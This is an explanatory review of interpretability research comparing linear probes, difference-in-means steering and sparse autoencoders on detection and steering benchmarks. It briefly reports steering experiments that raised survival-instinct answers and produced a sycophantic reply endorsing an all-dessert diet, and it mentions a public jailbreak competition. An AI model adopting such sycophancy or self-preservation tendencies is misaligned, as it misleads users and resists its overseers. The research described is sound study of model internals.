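# Whether linear probes and difference-in-means steering count as interpretability successes

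## Linear probes, difference-in-means steering and the research programmes in dispute

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a trained neural network computes between input and output, and try to work out what they mean. In language models, much of this work has gone into sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that break a model's internal state into many separate directions without human labels. On several tasks that matter for AI safety, sparse autoencoders performed worse than two older and much simpler methods, the linear probe and the difference-in-means vector.

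Researchers disagree over whether interpretability has failed or succeeded when its specialised methods lose to linear probes and difference-in-means steering. Losing to a simple baseline usually counts against the field that built the specialised method, but these two baselines also use the model's internals, whereas black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs.

### Activations and directions

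A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes something and adds the result to the list. The model then decodes the final list into a prediction of the next token (*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, 2023). The list at a given layer and token is called an activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues analysed Pythia-70M, a small model whose activations have 512 entries. Activations in the larger Pythia-410M have 1,024.

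We can picture an activation $x$ as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction $v$ is a vector in the same space along which some property is thought to vary. The dot product $v \cdot x$, the sum of the products of matching entries, gives a score for how far $x$ extends along $v$.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode many concepts as directions in activation space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits it into two parts. The first is that a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors, and the second is that the length of a concept's vector corresponds to the concept's intensity. The paper also distinguishes a weak version, in which some concepts work like this, from a strong version, in which all do. The strong version is known to fail for some models. The successes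 of probes, steering and sparse autoencoders all support the weak version, so every side in the dispute relies on it and it cannot be used to settle the dispute.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier with one weight for each entry of the activation. For a property that is either present or absent, it computes

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

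where $w$ is the vector of weights, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p$ reads as a probability. To fit the probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records one activation $x$ for each text at a chosen layer and token, and sets $y = 1$ where the property is present and $y = 0$ where it is absent. An optimiser then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the cross-entropy as small as possible:

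$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \left[\, y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) \,\right]$$

Confident mistakes increase this quantity the most. The procedure is called logistic regression, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used a version for many classes and compared their probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. They also note that the fitting problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured, with almost no increases along the way.

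Labelling the data takes the most work in training a probe, because somebody has to define the property precisely enough to build a dataset for it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can therefore find only concepts its maker was already looking for. They also warn that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily fit a coincidence in the training data. They recommend testing probes out of distribution, on data that differ in kind from the training data.

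### Difference-in-means vectors and steering

The second method does without an optimiser. The researcher averages the activations on examples with the property, averages those on examples without it, and subtracts:

$$v = \mathrm{mean}(x \mid \text{property}) - \mathrm{mean}(x \mid \text{no property})$$

The resulting vector $v$ can be used to detect the property in a new activation $x$ by checking whether $v \cdot x$ exceeds a threshold. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this method to separate true from false statements inside LLaMA-2 models and found it about as accurate as logistic regression. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, they add a correction for other properties that vary in the data, which makes the method equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, a statistical technique from 1936.

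The same vector can also change what the model does. In steering, a researcher replaces the activation during the model's run,

$$x \;\to\; x + \alpha v$$

and lets the later layers carry on from the altered value. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the property.

A toy example with two-entry activations shows how $v$ can be used both to classify and to steer. If the mean activation is (3, 1) on true statements and (1, 1) on false ones, then $v$ = (2, 0). The midpoint between the means scores 4, so 4 is a sensible threshold. A new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 5 and is classified as true. Steering a typical false-statement activation with $\alpha = 1$ moves it from (1, 1) to (3, 1), exactly the mean for true statements. Steering it with $\alpha = -1$ moves it to (−1, 1), well past the mean for false ones.

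Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied the whole procedure to seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (roughly, accepting changes to oneself). They ran each of a set of multiple-choice questions through Llama 2 Chat twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that displays the behaviour and once in the other letter. They recorded the activations at the letter, averaged the difference between the two activations over all pairs, and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. One test prompt was a proposal to eat only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector added at strength 2, the 7-billion-parameter model produced a reply describing this as a great idea. When the vector was subtracted, the reply was a refusal to recommend the diet.

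The effect of steering varied more across behaviours than that example suggests. On held-out questions in the 13-billion-parameter model, steering at a strength of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and of the answer showing a survival instinct from 0.35 to 0.63. The probability of the sycophantic answer fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, although steering was meant to raise it.

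Panickssery and colleagues computed each steering vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, but the method requires several choices, including the layer, the token and the steering strength $\alpha$. When they tested every layer, the effects were largest around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger. Marks and Tegmark read activations at the punctuation that closes a sentence, because activations at the last word sometimes clustered mainly by that word. Statements ending in "China", for example, clustered together whether they were true or false. The strength $\alpha$ is limited because large values degrade the text.

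The method also needs enough examples. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors built from 5 to 30 randomly drawn examples varied widely between draws, while those built from 200 to 500 were almost identical. Researchers using probes and difference-in-means detectors must also choose a layer, token and data, with a threshold in place of $\alpha$. The simple recipe is still in use, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it over several alternatives.

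### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and difference-in-means vectors both start from a property that somebody has already named, whereas the case for sparse autoencoders starts from the worry that nobody knows which properties to name. Cunningham and colleagues argue that reverse-engineering a network requires breaking it into smaller units that can be studied in isolation, and that individual neurons make poor units because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes some interference, which is tolerable as long as only a few of the concepts are active at once.

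If that picture is right, each activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set, and it should be possible to recover the set from activations alone. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $f$, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. This list is the sparse code. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from it. Each entry $f_i$ is the activity of one latent, and the matching column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is that latent's direction, so the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of directions. Training minimises

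$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

averaged over a large sample of activations. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second puts a price on activity, which drives most entries of $f$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. No label appears anywhere.

In the best-known demonstration, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The latents included one for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for internal conflicts and dilemmas. However, about 65% of the latents in the largest autoencoder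 were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

Templeton and colleagues gave two reasons to prefer this method over probing. First, it needs to be trained only once to yield millions of directions, and finding the relevant one then usually takes only one or a few prompts. Second, it can find concepts that nobody would have thought to label. They cited a network that plays Othello. Researchers first looked inside it for representations of black and white pieces, but the network had encoded each piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

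Templeton and colleagues also ran a small comparison with a simpler method, building difference vectors from the same handful of examples they had used to pick out a latent. They could not interpret any of these vectors from the texts that activated them most, and steering with the vectors failed in most cases, even where steering with the latent worked. They limited the finding to cases with very few examples and left open whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

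A latent can be compared with the simpler methods because its activity $f_i$ works as a detector and its direction $d_i$ works as a steering vector. The probe's $w$, the difference-in-means $v$ and the latent's $d_i$ are all vectors in the same space, and on any given task they are alternatives for the same role.

### Two programmes

Sparse autoencoders belong to mechanistic decomposition, one of the two opposing research programmes in this dispute. This programme aims to explain a model's behaviour by how its components work together, where a component is a neuron, a latent, or a circuit of several connected parts. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: decomposing the network, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for the first step. It produces candidate parts, but explaining how the network uses them takes further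 work.

Top-down interpretability is also called representation engineering, a name it got from *Representation Engineering* by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023). They study representations, which are patterns of activity across a whole population of neurons. They aim to locate high-level properties such as honesty or power-seeking in these patterns, and to monitor and control them, while leaving lower-level mechanisms aside. They borrow the contrast between studying representations and studying circuits from neuroscience, where one tradition explains thought by connections between individual cells and another by the activity of populations. They also doubt that anyone could explain a neural network fully in terms of circuits, even in principle. Their standard method was mostly to take the main axis of variation among differences between paired activations. They listed probes and differences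 of means, the two methods that later did so well, as options for researchers with labels.

Reviewers disagree about how to separate the programmes. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, put probing and representation engineering in a "concept-based" paradigm, separate from the mechanistic one. Sharkey and colleagues count both paradigms as mechanistic interpretability, with one working out the roles of given components and the other looking for components that fill given roles. When a probe beats a sparse autoencoder, it counts as a win for a rival programme under the first classification but as a result within one field under the second. Part of the dispute over which programme won is therefore about classification, which benchmarks will not settle.

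### Detection, evidence, control and causal tests

People in the debate also conflate four things researchers do with a direction, though success at one may imply little about the others.

When a probe is used only as a detector, its accuracy on the data it will be used on matters more than why it works. This accuracy is often reported as AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Even a probe that detects only a correlate of the property may be acceptable, as Sharkey and colleagues allow, provided that the correlation still holds on the new data.

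A probe can also be evidence of what a layer encodes. Alain and Bengio described probing as a way to find out whether part of a model holds information about some factor. But high accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. When they probed a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2%, because random layers can make data easier to classify. Marks and Tegmark found that in plain statements about which country a city is in, truth correlates strongly (0.85) with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so an accurate probe might be tracking probability. This would not matter for a detector tested only on plain statements, but it matters for a claim about what the layer encodes. They therefore added negated statements, for which the correlation is −0.63, and nonfactual texts with likely and unlikely endings.

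An engineer who wants only control can use a steering vector without knowing what it represents, as long as it reliably changes the output in the intended way and the output remains good text. Braun and colleagues tested steering on Llama 2 7B Chat across 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. On average, steering made the intended answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely for about a third of the individual questions, a share that ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Steering worked best where the differences between paired activations all pointed in roughly the same direction.

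A causal test checks whether the model's computation depends on the direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tests four kinds of truth probe this way, by intervening along each probe's direction to see whether the model moves toward or away from correct answers. Controls matter more here than in ordinary steering, since any large enough intervention may disturb the output. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length for comparison, and fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before evaluating any test answers.

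Even a clean result of this kind shows only that pushing along the direction has an effect. To test whether the activity is necessary, Zou and colleagues propose removing it and measuring what the model can no longer do. To test whether it is sufficient, they propose removing the whole concept, restoring that activity, and checking whether performance recovers. Their own experiments mostly used the two easier methods, correlation and manipulation.

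## Where the simple methods beat sparse autoencoders

The case against sparse autoencoders rests mainly on three studies from early 2025. Two compared methods for detecting a property, and the third compared methods for both detection and steering. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model actually uses, so a sparse autoencoder's latents can't be marked right or wrong directly. In all three studies, the researchers instead chose tasks with a clear score and checked whether latents did better than the alternatives.

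### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested detectors of harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. The team trained the detectors on 4,046 examples, validated them on 1,014, and tested them out of distribution on another 3,850. The test prompts came from different datasets and, unlike the training prompts, included harmful requests disguised to look innocent and innocent ones disguised to look harmful.

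Smith and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on the out-of-distribution test. An ordinary probe, called "dense" because it uses every entry of the activation, can easily fit coincidences in the training data. A k-sparse probe can use only k latents. If latents match real concepts, training should select the few relevant ones, and the probe should generalize to new data.

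Instead, the dense probe generalized better. At layer 20, its AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. The researchers then tried probes on k latents, with k from 2 to 50. They summarize these probes as fitting the training data well at about k = 20, though their detailed results show most of the gap closing from k = 5. With enough latents, the k-sparse probes were nearly perfect on data like the training data but distinctly worse out of distribution.

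One possible cause was that Google had trained the autoencoders on ordinary documents rather than on the model's own replies in conversation. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new ones on chat data did about as well.

Another possible cause was that the autoencoders discarded relevant information. To test this, the team trained a dense probe on the reconstructed activation $\hat{x}$ instead of the original $x$. This probe can use every latent, so a drop in its accuracy suggests that the reconstruction lost information. Its AUROC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on $x$ for in-distribution test data, but 0.048 lower out of distribution, or 0.039 lower with the chat-tuned autoencoder.

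The comparison favours the dense probe in two ways. First, the baseline of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement, so latents could at best have matched it, though Smith and colleagues had decided in advance that coming close by a different route would count in the method's favour. Second, the dense probe was compared on data that the team had cleaned up after inspecting the latents. They found that a latent for question marks separated the two classes well, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other quirks before the final comparison, and they concede that the dense probe would presumably have learned them otherwise. They suspect, however, that a simpler method would have found the same problems.

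Smith and colleagues also say they are unsure why the sparse autoencoder did worse. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect sparse autoencoder would do worse. Or the concepts may be there and the autoencoder may have failed to learn them. The researchers did not think this result alone justified changing course, but after other groups reported similar results, they gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and kept the autoencoders as one tool among several.

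### 113 classification tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 datasets, so its results depend less on the choice of any one dataset. Each dataset poses a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and the group repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

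For each task, the sparse autoencoder probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

With many autoencoders and settings to try, some combination will win on any given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard classifiers available and once with the sparse-autoencoder probes added. The difference between the two test scores measures what the autoencoders add when the method is chosen without using the test data.

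With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked a sparse-autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score went slightly down. The authors had expected little here, since plentiful data lets a dense probe find a good direction by itself. They had hoped for more under four harder conditions:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples. Adding sparse-autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average gain at any size.
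- **Class imbalance:** positive examples making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data. Again there was no meaningful gain at any ratio.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped. Corrupted labels make validation scores untrustworthy, so the group compared one sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and it did no better.
- **Distribution shift:** eight tasks with altered test prompts, for instance in another language. Logistic regression generalised better overall.

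One of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", shows how a latent can fail. The autoencoder had a latent that seemed to fit the task, with an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations. When the group translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate only for English text.

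Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain a 2024 report by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that autoencoder latents slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Bricken's team had used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas most probes read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a sample of their datasets, the autoencoders' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baseline use the whole prompt too, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the win rate fell to 8.7%.

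In a blog post, the two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, describe a recurring pattern: they would get a promising result for sparse autoencoders, look for a stronger baseline, and see the advantage disappear. They add that they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

They still think latents can be useful for inspecting data. One latent that appeared to respond to ungrammatical sentences also responded to some that a well-known grammar dataset had labelled as grammatical. A panel of three language models judged about 25% of the dataset's labels to be wrong. On those examples the single latent considerably outperformed logistic regression, although all the classifiers had similar accuracy overall. Logistic regression could also reveal the labelling errors if someone thought to look for them. They found this much easier with latents, because a public website already lists descriptions and examples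 for them, and they doubt their baseline would catch a quirk that was only the second or third strongest signal in the data.

A linear probe has also outperformed sparse autoencoder latents outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies both methods to a physics model with 256-entry activations. A linear probe predicts one kind of reconstruction error with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent meets the validation criteria for that task. According to the paper, this is unsurprising because a probe trains on the label and can combine all 256 entries, while a latent does neither.

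### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests many methods on the same two tasks, concept detection and steering. It uses 500 concepts, each a short description from a public catalogue for Gemma Scope, Google's set of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. An automated system wrote each description from the text that activates a particular latent, so every concept in the benchmark already has a latent that supposedly represents it.

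For each concept, the methods that need training data received 144 examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the positive ones. The detection test also included deliberately confusing negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For steering, the group altered the model while it answered ordinary instructions and had GPT-4o-mini grade each answer from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether the concept appears ($c$), whether the answer still addresses the instruction ($i$), and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

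$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which punishes a failure on any one count. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single grade of 0 gives 0. A steering vector strong enough to force the concept into every sentence gains nothing if the text falls apart.

The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
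| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent from the catalogue | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer. LAT is the standard method of Zou and colleagues, applied here to random pairs of activations. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, and LoReFT does so by training small edits to its activations. Prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present or, for steering, putting a written instruction before the user's request.

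Difference-in-means scored highest at detection, but it was statistically tied with the linear probe and ReFT-r1. The latents taken from the catalogue scored far lower. When Wu and colleagues instead used the 144 labelled examples to search for the best latent, the sparse autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap. Most of its deficit at detection therefore came from using the wrong latent for the concept. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the passages were fairly easy to tell apart by vocabulary.

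The methods ranked differently on steering. Difference-in-means beat the sparse autoencoder, 0.239 to 0.165, and won 58.7% of concept-by-concept comparisons, counting ties as half. But prompting scored almost four times as high as difference-in-means, and fine-tuning also scored well above it. The linear probe, among the best detectors, steered worse than the sparse autoencoder. Using labels to choose the latent, which had greatly improved detection, made steering slightly worse.

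AxBench is evidence for simple interpretability methods in detection but not in steering. The best detector was a direction in activation space that anyone can compute from labelled examples. For steering, plain-English instructions worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and difference-in-means did well only compared with other fixed vectors.

ReFT-r1 is a partial exception. On the smaller model at layer 10, it scored 0.633, close to prompting's 0.698. On the larger model it fell well behind, because prompting improved a great deal with size, to about 1.07, and ReFT-r1 did not.

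### Choosing better latents

Critics of AxBench have mostly accepted its scoring and disputed its choice of latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that a latent can respond to a concept in the text the model reads or push the model to write about that concept. They scored latents on both and found that most did well on only one. The catalogue describes latents by what they respond to, so many of them are unsuited to steering.

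Their remedy is to filter latents by an output score, which estimates how much each latent affects what the model writes. With this filter, at layer 31 sparse autoencoders scored higher than all other methods that work on activations, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best such method's score. This comparison excludes prompting.

Later work found the output-score filter less dependable. *From Input to Output* (2026) tests it on 500 concepts with Gemma 2 2B, alongside a new filter in which a language model judges evidence about both what activates a latent and what the latent does. Averaged over every share of latents a filter might keep, the new filter's steering score was 23.2% higher than with no filter and 30.5% higher than with the output score, so the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026)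 also finds that taking the latents with the highest statistical scores does not yield the best steering. It found that latents similar to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, and recommends considering neighbouring latents too.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report the largest improvement. They blamed the poor scores on the catalogue's descriptions, which Wu and colleagues had themselves called a partial cause. Instead of automatic descriptions, they used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They measured how often each latent was active in each post and how well this predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They tuned the procedure only on layer 32, then steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents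 at layers 17 and 32.

On several of the sites, the sparse autoencoder matched the score of about 0.6 that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA on the same model, more than three times the score of the catalogue latents. It still scored below prompting, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The output score contributed only modestly to the gain, most of which seems to have come from the better labels.

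The scores are not directly comparable with the originals, however, because Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from the catalogue, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs that matched best. Their result shows how well good latents can steer, which is of limited help when a concept has no good latent. The LoRA score also comes from the old concepts. Prompting scored higher when Jørgensen and Hansen reran it on their new concepts, possibly because the labels were simpler, and LoRA and difference-in-means might have improved too. Wu and colleagues also tuned the steering strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen present their per-latent tuning as a departure from AxBench.

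Another point from Jørgensen and Hansen may help explain why the linear probe detects so well but steers so badly. A classifier's weights don't necessarily show what the signal looks like, because some may only cancel out noise. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore steer with a latent's decoder direction, which has to reconstruct the activation, rather than with its encoder weights, which are used for detection. Even so, they call steering "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

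The 2025 LoRA score now looks low. Wu and colleagues reported about 0.64 for LoRA on Gemma 2 2B, and about 0.70 to 0.73 for prompting. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the same model, using 500 AxBench concepts and the original grading prompts. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but matching the 2025 LoRA score no longer means matching good fine-tuning. It is also less certain that prompting beats fine-tuning on Gemma 2 2B.

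### How far to trust the benchmarks

All these comparisons depend on benchmarks, and the benchmarks for sparse autoencoders have had problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite for comparing sparse autoencoders. He repeated each measure with different random seeds, tracked it through training, and, where possible, applied it to artificial data whose true concepts he knew.

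Two of the six measures failed badly. One tests how well an autoencoder helps remove a misleading correlation, and a perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on it. At some settings, autoencoders scored lower on both measures the longer they trained. The most reliable measure used the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. Its scores varied by about 0.2% across repeated runs with the same autoencoder, and a related version of the test tracked true quality reasonably well on the artificial data. But even this measure was poor at distinguishing similar autoencoders.

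The audit weakens claims that sparse autoencoders are improving more than it weakens the finding that they lose to probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. More recent papers still use the 113 tasks to compare designs, and the differences are small. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that a new way of learning directions performs close to the best existing autoencoders. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a new training objective scores 0.004 lower in AUROC, a difference that held across ten probe seeds but came from a single pair of autoencoders. Chanin also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random directions matched trained autoencoders on several measures, including sparse probing. If that result holds up, a good score on those measures is weak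 evidence of what training has achieved.

AxBench was not part of the audit, but it also has problems. Jørgensen and Hansen found that its AI grader gave some answers a 0 for the target topic even though they plainly contained it. In their small trial, students tended to grade some aspects more generously than the AI did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the grader favoured particular methods.

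A more basic limit is that the three studies overlap. All of them relied mainly on Gemma 2 and the Gemma Scope autoencoders, and the main check on another model family was the Llama experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on both the DeepMind study and the 113-task study. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders in general than agreement between three independent tests would be.

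### Current standing

The table sets out each comparison as of late 2026, with the labels that the winner and runner-up need.

| Task | Winner | Runner-up | Labels needed | Current standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent, out of distribution | Dense linear probe (0.999) | Probes using sparse-autoencoder latents | 4,046 labelled prompts for both | The probe's lead stands on this dataset, but its near-perfect score left no room for another method to win |
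| 113 classification tasks | Standard classifiers on raw activations | Probes using 16 or 128 latents | Up to 1,024 labelled texts per task for both | No consistent gain from latents in any condition; newer autoencoder designs differ little |
| Concept detection on AxBench | Difference-in-means, tied with the linear probe and ReFT-r1 | Prompting | 144 examples per concept for the winners; only a description for prompting | Sparse autoencoders come close when labels guide the choice of latent |
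| Steering on AxBench | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Only a description for prompting; 72 positive examples per concept for fine-tuning | Well-chosen latents match the 2025 LoRA score but not prompting; better-tuned LoRA may now rival prompting on the smaller model |

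## The case that the result vindicates top-down interpretability

Sparse autoencoders performed worse than methods that start from a named property and search the whole activation for it. Supporters of top-down interpretability had recommended this approach since 2023, and some took the result as confirmation. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, set out the fullest version of this reading with Hiscott in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. The essay appeared in the online magazine AI Frontiers in May 2025, two months after DeepMind's negative results.

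### The argument from complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott class large models as complex systems, which have huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections and behave in ways that a handful of those components would not. Scientists rarely study such systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists don't follow individual air molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Andy Zou, first author of *Representation Engineering*, gives an example from physics in the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, but the ideal gas law predicts the state of the gas from its pressure, volume and temperature, without anyone tracking individual molecules.

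The essay next argues that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind can't fully capture an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights fill terabytes, whereas the explanation has to fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If so short an explanation were complete, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. It will therefore leave out the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that safety risks often arise in these cases.

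They then turn to the field's record and list five disappointments:

- Pictures of what excites single neurons in image classifiers, a technique from 2015, are often hard to interpret, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter to a decision, barely changed in a 2020 test when researchers randomised layers of the network.
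- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset.
- A months-long analysis of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, found neurons involved in a task, but they performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

They argue that representation engineering already produces useful results, since researchers have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, and to remove dangerous knowledge. They conclude that the field should put fewer resources into mechanistic work and plan as if it will fail, though researchers need not abandon it.

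The most striking practical evidence comes from Zou's talk. His company, Gray Swan AI, ran a public competition to jailbreak 25 models, that is, to get around their safety training. Attackers broke all the models from other sources within about an hour, while some of the company's own Cygnet models were still unbroken after a month. Its engineers had identified the internal representations that lead to harmful answers and fine-tuned the models to disrupt them. However, they had also used other techniques on Cygnet, and the attackers could only send it prompts. The defense also relied on fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence on whether a fixed vector should beat a sparse autoencoder.

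### How representation engineering reads a concept

Zou and colleagues modelled their standard method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), on brain imaging. The researcher first gives the model a task that should evoke the concept. To read happiness, for example, the researcher puts each scenario into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of happiness in it and breaks off just before the amount. The researcher then records the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer. For a behaviour such as honesty, the researcher runs the model on the same statement twice, instructing it to pretend to be an honest person the first time and a dishonest one the second, and records the activations at the statement's tokens.

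The next step is to subtract one activation in each pair from the other and scale the result to length one. For honesty this gives

$$\delta_i = (-1)^i \, \frac{h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}}{\lVert h_i^{+} - h_i^{-} \rVert}$$

where $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations under the two instructions, and the factor $(-1)^i$ reverses every other difference. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the differences vary most. It normally begins by subtracting their average, so without the reversals the part that all the pairs share would vanish before the search began. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough.

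Zou and colleagues call the procedure unsupervised because the search itself uses no labels. It still needs a few labels afterwards, because a principal component is an axis and doesn't show which end means "honest". In one experiment, they used 25 labelled examples to identify that end and choose the layer.

A difference-in-means vector and a principal component can point in very different directions on the same data. Take two-entry activations again, with truth in the first entry and topic in the second. Suppose two true statements have activations (3, 6) and (3, −4), and two false ones have (1, 6) and (1, −4). The means are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the difference in means is (2, 0), and topic has cancelled out. If the researcher pairs true and false statements on the same topic, each difference is also (2, 0). Reversing every other difference makes them vary only along the first entry, so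 the principal component picks out truth. But if the researcher pairs statements at random, many of the differences will be (2, 10), (2, −10) or their reverses. These vary much more along the second entry, so the principal component picks out topic instead.

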